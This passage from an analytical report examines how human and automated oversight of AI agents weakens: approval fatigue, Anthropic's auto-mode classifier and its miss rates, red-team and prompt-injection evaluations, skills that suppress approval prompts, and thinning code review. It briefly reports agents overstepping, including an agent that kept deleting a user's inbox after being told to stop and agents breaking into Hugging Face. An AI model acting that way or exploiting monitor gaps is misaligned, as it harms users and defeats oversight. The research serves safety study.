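An agent's past success is especially poor evidence that it is safe from attackers. An attacker may ignore an agent that can only read public documents but take an interest once it can make payments, so a company's decision to trust the agent with more can itself increase the danger. NASA's trust in its O-rings, by contrast, did not make them more likely to fail. Rehberger's claim that companies are lowering their guard is an informed observation, but the passages Willison quotes do not measure how many have done so.

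Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make a broader argument about the companies that build the models. They identify four mechanisms in past disasters (*Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) and argue that AI laboratories now show all four at once:

- Production pressure: competition moves the burden of proof to those who argue for caution.
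- False assurance from prior success: a model passes its tests, nothing terrible follows its release, and the developer takes this as validation of both the model and the tests. It then becomes harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model.
- Structural secrecy: safety teams, product teams and leaders work with different information and incentives, so a worrying finding may never influence the decision to release.
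- Eroded independent oversight: developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and most of the expertise needed to check them is inside the same companies.

The public evidence is best for the fourth, because developers publish policies that set out who makes the decisions. False assurance and structural secrecy are harder to establish from outside, because doing so requires internal records of what people knew and how they used earlier releases to justify later ones. Barkett and colleagues do not have such records. They say that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but does not prove it, and that resignations by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

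They also point out that AI failures are harder to measure than a worn O-ring. NASA could express its standard in thousandths of an inch, so historians can follow each change. When a laboratory moves from "the model never does this" to "the model rarely does this, and only in tests", there may be no comparable number to show how far the standard has moved. AI companies do have one advantage, which is that they can record what an agent does as it happens. Vaughan said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that engineers had no readings from the O-rings in flight and learned nothing until the vehicle returned.

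### Telling drift from learning

Vaughan studied NASA because a shuttle had exploded. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators had done so because the cases ended in disaster. Like Rasmussen's accidents, these cases leave out organisations that drifted without a disaster, as well as those that were right to relax their standards.

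NASA's record provides part of the missing comparison. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, and more than 700 parts were in the same official risk category as the boosters. Engineers judged anomalies acceptable on other components too, but only O-ring erosion and foam strikes each destroyed a shuttle. Some of the other anomalies may have been just as dangerous and NASA may have been lucky, but grounding the fleet over every repeatedly accepted anomaly would have stopped it many times for problems that never caused an accident. Repeated acceptance is therefore a reason to re-examine a system, but not enough to conclude that it is unsafe.

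Hindsight also biases which evidence investigators collect. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the *Challenger* launch, but the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan argues that because the investigators knew the outcome, they looked for witnesses who could explain a bad decision. Anyone investigating an AI incident could make the same mistake by collecting the warnings that came true and leaving out those that did not.

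*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examined 18 AI incidents from 2026, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI team had noticed problematic behaviour by late May, but the company responded inadequately and resumed evaluations after a partial fix. This resembles the early part of Vaughan's sequence, but Lemieux and Abouzeid still call normalisation of deviance a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation "cannot show repeated acceptance". They could study only incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, and they had no cases in which similar decisions turned out well.

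Barkett and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis with public documents. Researchers would code each revision of a laboratory's safety policy as stricter or looser and compare its timing with other events. Revisions should follow new safety information if the laboratory is learning, but become more permissive and follow competitors' moves if its standards are drifting. The test is useful but rough, because a competitor's release may itself contain safety information, and a company may wait for a convenient moment to make a change it could have justified earlier.

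A single organisation can test a change to its standard more sharply by writing down a prediction first. Suppose Tarn's risk officer is considering whether to let the agent restart services alone. Before deciding, she could write down that no more than three of the next 300 restarts will need an engineer to step in, and that the permission lapses if a fourth does. She would also list the services and conditions the trial covers. If the prediction holds, she has learned something about restarts under those conditions. If she instead looks at the 300 restarts afterwards and decides that seven interventions were tolerable, she has chosen the standard to fit the result.

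The O-ring history suggests that the part of her note about the permission lapsing matters as much as the prediction. Thiokol did make a prediction in 1984, when it calculated a maximum depth of erosion and argued that a ring eroded that far would still seal. In April 1985 a primary seal in a nozzle joint failed and gas reached the backup. Although this was not one of the joints between booster segments, NASA considered the failure serious enough to impose a launch constraint. The constraint did not require the shuttle to stay on the ground until the joint was fixed, and the same project manager could waive it before each flight.

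## Why people stop checking the actions they approve

Even a strict safety standard has no effect if the person applying it has stopped checking. Tarn's engineers had stopped checking database changes and approved them within seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who must repeatedly click "approve". Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and much of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from the company's own data.

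### The cost of a careful check

Suppose that one in 1,000 of Tarn's database requests is dangerous, and that reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. At 60 requests a day, the engineers would spend 20 minutes a day reading and would meet a dangerous request about once every 17 working days, or once in about five and a half hours of reading. That time is well spent if it saves the customer database, but on any given day the engineers will almost certainly find nothing.

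People also check less when a machine usually gets things right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people monitored automation too little, a problem known as complacency, when other tasks competed for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. People also showed automation bias, following a decision aid's bad advice or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Automation bias affected both individuals and teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

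This research predates AI agents, but people who use agents nearly always have competing tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to get worse over time, because people who hand over their work lose practice in the skills they need to spot mistakes.

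### Why people miss rare dangers

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

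Trained professionals make the same mistake at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory sitting, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all of them. The two settings differed in other ways too, although radiologists might be expected to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

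Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe two changes that could explain the misses. People who rarely see a target demand more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless item stays about the same. In several experiments, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. An approver gets something like this feedback, because almost every approval passes without a problem.

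Habit can make people miss a dangerous command even when it is in plain sight. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some people searching images get so used to answering "absent" that they press the button before they have finished deciding. Reading a command is different from searching an image, but someone who has just clicked "allow" forty times could do the same.

### Anthropic's test of human approvers

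Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, each of which asks them to approve a single command. An attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this rate proves little on its own. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. The two rates do not measure the same thing, because people can reject a plan for reasons of taste, but they do suggest that users engage more with one large decision than with many small ones.

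To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

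Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated classifier it wanted to use instead of the prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring their approval as a second check would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify changing the product's default. The testers were also working in a test environment with databases that weren't theirs, and people are probably more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere, but it would have to be far off for per-action approval to look like a dependable safeguard.

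### Turning the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) to run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allowed every shell command. Far more allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can also delete files or send data. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

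Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

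Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting suggest safety was seldom their main concern. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also has to come before the damage, and an agent can delete a file faster than a person can notice. The comparison is between users with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may come from cautious people quitting early.

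In the February study, Anthropic also claims that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Anthropic also cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that its model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

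Anthropic acknowledges that these two measures are not directly comparable, because METR's hours are the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model runs. The larger problem with treating the difference as unused room for autonomy is that how much autonomy a model can safely have depends on what it does when it fails. The METR estimate is for tasks the model fails half the time, in tests where failure has no real consequences.

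Sometimes approval prompts become less frequent without the user deciding to reduce them. Agents can load "skills", reusable instruction files that people share and copy. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million skills and estimated that about one in 17 contains an instruction that reduces human control, such as telling the agent to proceed without approval. Most of these instructions apply in all circumstances, and most are there for convenience, not as attacks. Nearly three times as many skills contain an instruction that increases human control, but a person who installs one that reduces it may get fewer approval requests without knowing why.

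### Rules that people write in advance

If people stop paying attention to individual requests, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when they have time to think. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

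One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach stopped | Overreach prompts that users approved |
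|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, they still differed significantly from the group that approved every action, but no longer from the group with the model. The main reason they stopped so little was that they rarely used their rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked. Yan could not establish why they approved more than the other groups, but they may have felt that setting up a policy had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling did not indicate how much overreach they stopped.

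Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, but a traveller may be glad of an unrequested call to confirm a flight. The scripted day was also short, and no real money or data was at stake.

In Yan's study, the group that had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the low-prevalence effect would predict a difference in this direction, because seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach and Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command in a whole session.

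The model in the second group flagged all seven overreach actions, and users approved 46% of them anyway. Automated review may therefore achieve little if its only response to a suspicious action is to ask a person who is inclined to approve it.

### Whether a classifier should replace the approver

Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks a suspicious action instead of asking the user to approve it. A second model checks the riskier commands before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator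 had already chosen another mode.

One can see auto mode as an improvement in oversight or as an expansion of autonomy in which the vendor's classifier becomes the reviewer. Which description fits depends partly on how carefully the user was checking before. In the August experiment, 86.4% of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past the classifier. For users like these testers, auto mode would let more dangerous actions through only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. But for a careful reviewer who catches 95%, switching to the classifier would more than double the number that get through.

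Many users are more like the testers than the careful reviewer. For those who had switched off the checks, auto mode adds one, and it ignores rules that allow any Python script to run. Their actual autonomy settings become stricter, although they see fewer prompts.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

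The classifier has also performed worse on difficult cases. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tested it on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real sessions with employees, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

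The same evaluation shows how much the vendor decides for its customers. The classifier's first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage reduced the wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic shipped the version with both stages. That was a decision about acceptable risk, made by a company that benefits when customers use its agent more. It may have been the right choice, because users who face too many interruptions turn the checks off. Customers can add their own rules, but most people keep the defaults.

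Replacing many human approvers with one classifier also changes how failures spread. Inattentive people miss different things at different times, but a classifier could miss the same kind of action for every customer. An attacker who finds such a gap can use it repeatedly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic hired to attack the classifier, found gaps of this kind. After Anthropic made changes, the classifier missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The attacks were deliberately hard, so 7% does not estimate the miss rate in normal use.

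In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection against the agent in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection probably came from the models themselves.

Auto mode also leads people to hand over more work. The robotics company Nuro, for example, uses it to run research agents overnight. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who adopted auto mode, though keen users may have been more likely to adopt it. People then check the finished code instead, which can overwhelm reviewers too.

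The evidence suggests that the classifier judges individual actions better than the typical distracted user does. But it does not amount to an oversight review, because Anthropic itself decided that auto mode was safe enough to be the default. It brought in outside testers first, but they could not block the launch. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. Anthropic says it used the August findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published figures cover only Claude Code.

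### Making approval work better

An organisation can ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that it is better to ask a person to approve a plan for a whole task than each of its steps. But a plan is only a statement of intent, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The agent's actions must therefore be checked against the plan, and software is better suited than a tired person to checking hundreds of them.

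People could then concentrate on the actions they cannot undo. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an organisation whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would need about eight careful human decisions a day. A larger share of those eight than of all 1,000 would be worth refusing, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. The estimate came from Anthropic's own model, which had incomplete information about what the customers' systems did, and the share would be higher for an agent that works on databases. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel and the option to undo the action afterwards.

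Some actions should be off limits regardless of the approver's judgement at the time. In auto mode, the classifier has instructions never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule on private data would have stopped all the overreach in that category without blocking anything the task needed, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. In other categories, participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

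A limit is firmest when the agent has no means of crossing it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Using a model to recognise forbidden actions is safer than instructing the agent, but still imperfect. When Yan used a model to sort tools by their consequences and simulated "never" rules, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. For the worst outcomes, it is safer to withhold the password or permission the agent would need.

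Hsu and colleagues suggest planting test cases to measure reviewers' attention, and these may also improve it. Airports in many countries already use them, projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and then telling the screener that the weapon was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that planted targets followed by feedback improved the detection of real ones. The improvement was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so a reviewer who practises on fake deletions may get no better at spotting a data leak.

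It takes many more planted tests to improve people's attention than to measure it. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one search in six contained a planted target. At Tarn that would mean about a dozen fake requests a day on top of the sixty real ones. The mammogram study added so few cancers that radiologists saw them barely more often than usual. That was enough to measure misses but not to reduce them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. Tarn could start with one or two fake requests a week and use the results to decide whether an engineer's approval still counts as a check.

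Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction at important moments. Rotation seems sensible given how quickly Anthropic's testers got worse within a session. The case for friction is less clear, because Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly, including one that forced them to wait before answering. Making an engineer wait five seconds before each approval would add five minutes to a day of sixty approvals, and might not make the engineer check more carefully.

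## What happens to code review when AI writes most of the code

A developer who lets an agent run commands unattended can still have someone check the finished work. In most software teams that check is code review, in which a colleague reads a pull request before anyone merges it. On the scale used earlier, an agent whose pull requests need a colleague's approval is at "act on approval". If the colleague approves without reading, the agent is in practice at "act and report". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each reported that AI wrote at least 75% of their new code.

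### What code review is for

The most obvious purpose of code review is to find defects, but reviewers also learn how the codebase is changing, teach less experienced colleagues, and take on some of the responsibility for the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit bargain in which authors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. When an author submits generated code without understanding it, the reviewer has to make sense of the change as well as review it.

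Developers seem to be unable to explain their own code changes more often. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said less often. Reviewing also felt less like mentoring to 62%. However, 47% said that pull requests lacking the necessary context had become rarer, perhaps because AI tools write long descriptions, while 20% said they had become more common. Only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who find review frustrating may have been more likely to reply.

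### The arithmetic of review load

Suppose ten engineers each spend an hour a day on review and take 20 minutes over each change. Together they can review 30 changes a day. If agents help the team write 45 a day and review continues at the same pace, the backlog grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 300 changes, a ten-day wait. The reviewers could keep up by spending 13 minutes on each change, or by reading 30 properly and letting 15 through unread. They could also increase their combined review time from ten hours a day to 15, but that would use up some of the time the agents saved.

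Longer changes make this worse. If the number of changes grows by a factor *v*, their average length by *s* and the total time for review by *r*, the time available for each line is multiplied by:

*r* / (*v* × *s*)

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that, within a year, merged changes became 106% longer and each developer submitted 51% more changes a month, mostly because of AI agents. If developers spent the same total time on review as before, the time per line would have fallen by about two-thirds. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Spending less time per line is sometimes fine, since test data needs less attention than code that moves money, but few teams could cut reading time by two-thirds without missing more problems.

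### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed customer-support software company with several hundred engineers through this change. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI coding tools. The analysis covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

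The company reached the target in the tenth month. To estimate how much of the gain came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the gain appeared across all developers at once in early 2026, so it could have had other causes. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

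The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
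| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages refer to a total that had tripled, so the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, so these figures measure recorded review activity and are only weak evidence of how carefully reviewers read.

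During 2025, the company's 90th-percentile time to finish a pull request rose to a peak of about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026, mainly because the company found ways to have fewer changes wait for a person. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and then stayed around 73, compared with 63 before the rise.

He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. They compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, using the company's own label to identify the AI-written ones. Those also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. Human review became less common for code in general, but the target did not measure this because it counted only merged pull requests.

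### Why steady revert rates are weak evidence

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. If lighter review had let through many more serious faults, this share should have risen, so the decline is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same.

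If the share of code changes that fail stays constant, more changes still mean more failures. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of faulty changes, which went up.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and choose to undo the change instead of repairing it. When agents make repairs easy, developers may write a fix instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or new ones. They found that developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but this check would miss a fault that a colleague fixed or one that surfaced a month later. They also had no data on outages or whether the code had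 become harder to maintain.

### What automated review can replace

An automated reviewer is usually an AI model that reads a proposed change and writes comments on it. Some companies also let it approve the change. Opinions differ sharply on how much human review to keep. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The guidelines of the Debian operating system project, by contrast, require human review of every pull request.

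In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not. This is most likely because people with the heaviest loads turn to AI for help, so it does not show that the tools fail, but it does suggest that they have not removed the bottleneck. Interviewees also described pressure from code authors. One said, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

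Software practitioners disagree about how many defects automated reviewers catch. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed their blog posts, articles and forum threads. Some writers said the tools find security flaws that span several files. Others said the tools flag style issues and miss faults that appear only when many people use the system at once. At He and colleagues' company, automated review may have caught more defects than the human reviews it replaced, since many of those were probably cursory, but nobody measured this.

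Code review also teaches colleagues how new code works. Even a tool that caught every defect would not replace this, and after a failure there might be nobody who understood the code well enough to repair it quickly. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had built a review agent but hesitated to let it run on its own because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

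### Why studies of open-source projects disagree

Researchers can compare thousands of projects using public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Studies appear to contradict each other on the share of agent-written or AI-assisted pull requests that get no human review, with figures of 84%, 29% and 12%.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. The study counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no comments, because it could not distinguish a silent approval from no review at all. At He and colleagues' company, that rule would have classed about half of all pull requests as lacking human review even though a person had approved them.

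Bodkin and colleagues used a looser definition in their study of 2,135 AI research and development repositories. They counted any formal review by someone other than the author, and found one for 71% of merged pull requests with traceable AI use in June 2026. Most of these reviews were probably brief. Excluding the accounts that submitted the most code, only 20% to 26% of merged pull requests had a human comment on a specific line.

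The choice of repositories also affects the results. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the share with no visible human involvement was 70% for agents and 69% for people. The 84% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers treat agents more leniently. The kind of involvement did differ. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes instructed an AI agent, for example to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes.

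Researchers also have to decide who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues collected the pull request histories of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026 and recorded who had taken part in discussing each merged change. These are averages across projects:

| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
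| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who ran the agent counts as the author, someone independent reviewed 25% of agent-written changes and 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as the author, that developer becomes an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to 66%. Depending on the definition, agent-written changes get either about half as much independent review as human-written ones or considerably more. The first, stricter definition is better for judging oversight, because a developer who asked for a change usually wants to see it merged.

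The way projects are weighted can also create or remove a difference between the review rates for AI-written and other changes. Suppose two projects have equally large teams. One reviews 90% of its changes and gets 100 AI-written changes and 900 others. The other reviews 60% and gets 900 AI-written changes and 100 others. Neither treats AI-written code differently, but across both projects people review 63% of the AI-written changes and 87% of the rest. Giving the two teams equal weight produces a rate of 75% for both types of change.

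Something similar may explain Bodkin and colleagues' results. When they pooled all pull requests, the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones than for the others. When they weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, the gap disappeared. The weighted figure is a better measure of how a typical contributor's team behaves, and the pooled figure of how much unreviewed code enters the software. Many AI tools also leave no trace, so the "non-AI" group certainly includes some AI-written code, which makes the comparison less reliable.

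Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine updates that need little review. In repositories that were active throughout the study, the review rate also fell less, to about 40%. Still, one would expect a decline from the load arithmetic, because reviewers have the least time per change for the accounts that submit the most.

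The most encouraging trend is in Agarwal and colleagues' data, where the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. The share for human-written changes held steady at 14%. Projects may have experimented with agents at first and later brought them under their normal rules. But Agarwal and colleagues count the developer who ran the agent as a human reviewer, and large projects dominate their pooled figure. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends can be real if more changes get a review and each review is shallower. In Bodkin and colleagues' repositories, comments per thousand lines fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, for AI-assisted and other code alike, although the line counts include automatically generated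 files that nobody would read.

Projects that merged some changes unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agent-written changes to tests, 41% of agent-written refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of agent-written bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects skip review where they see less risk. That is reasonable if they judge the risk correctly, but a faulty test can hide later faults from everyone who relies on it.

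### Remedies for overloaded reviewers

He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output. A company could, for example, require a written human comment on a certain share of important changes. No one has tested whether this works, and a depth target, like an output target, can distort behaviour. Reviewers who must leave a comment can write "looks good". Measures of whether reviewers understood the code would be harder to fake, such as the proportion of planted faults they find or their answers in the comprehension audits that Bodkin et al. propose.

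A company can also decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Meta does this with a system called RADAR, which had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them when Adams and colleagues reported on it. Before merging a change, RADAR checks where it came from, predicts how likely it is to cause an incident, has an AI model review the code, and runs automated validation. The AI reviewer must be highly confident that every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code.

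At Meta, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest predicted risk qualify by default. The limit is 50% for changes that an AI agent makes by following an approved set of instructions for one narrow, repeated task, provided that previous changes made from that set caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reversed or rejected them. Meta also caps the number of changes merged each day from each set, and permanently excludes some sets that caused incidents or affect sensitive areas. It excludes sets with "test" in their name too, so that nobody automates changes to the testing system without human oversight. Many open-source projects, by contrast, leave agents' tests unreviewed.

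Changes that went through RADAR were a third as likely to be reverts and a fiftieth as likely to cause an incident as other changes. But Meta chose them because they were low-risk, and that alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues give an example of how the risk score can work, in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in the remaining 90% would then be about 14 times less likely to cause an incident than one in the riskiest 10%, whoever reviewed it. To learn what human review adds, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the results. The published figures still show that a company can run such a list at scale without an obvious rise in failures.

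Adding a kind of change to the list gives the agent more autonomy, so that decision needs an oversight review. At Meta, each organisation within the company can set its own risk threshold. This lets people who know the code choose the threshold, but it also lets a team with a long queue loosen the rule that is slowing it down.

Limiting the size of changes is meant to address the most frequent complaint in Newman and colleagues' survey. Almost half of respondents said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this had become more common, while 13% said it had become less common. Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners also found support for narrow scope, evidence of testing and a named owner for AI-written changes. Neither survey tested a size limit. Smaller changes are probably easier to understand, but splitting a 600-line change into six leaves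 the same 600 lines to read and adds five approvals, which could worsen approval fatigue. If the company also rewards the number of merged pull requests, a size limit gives developers another reason to split their work.

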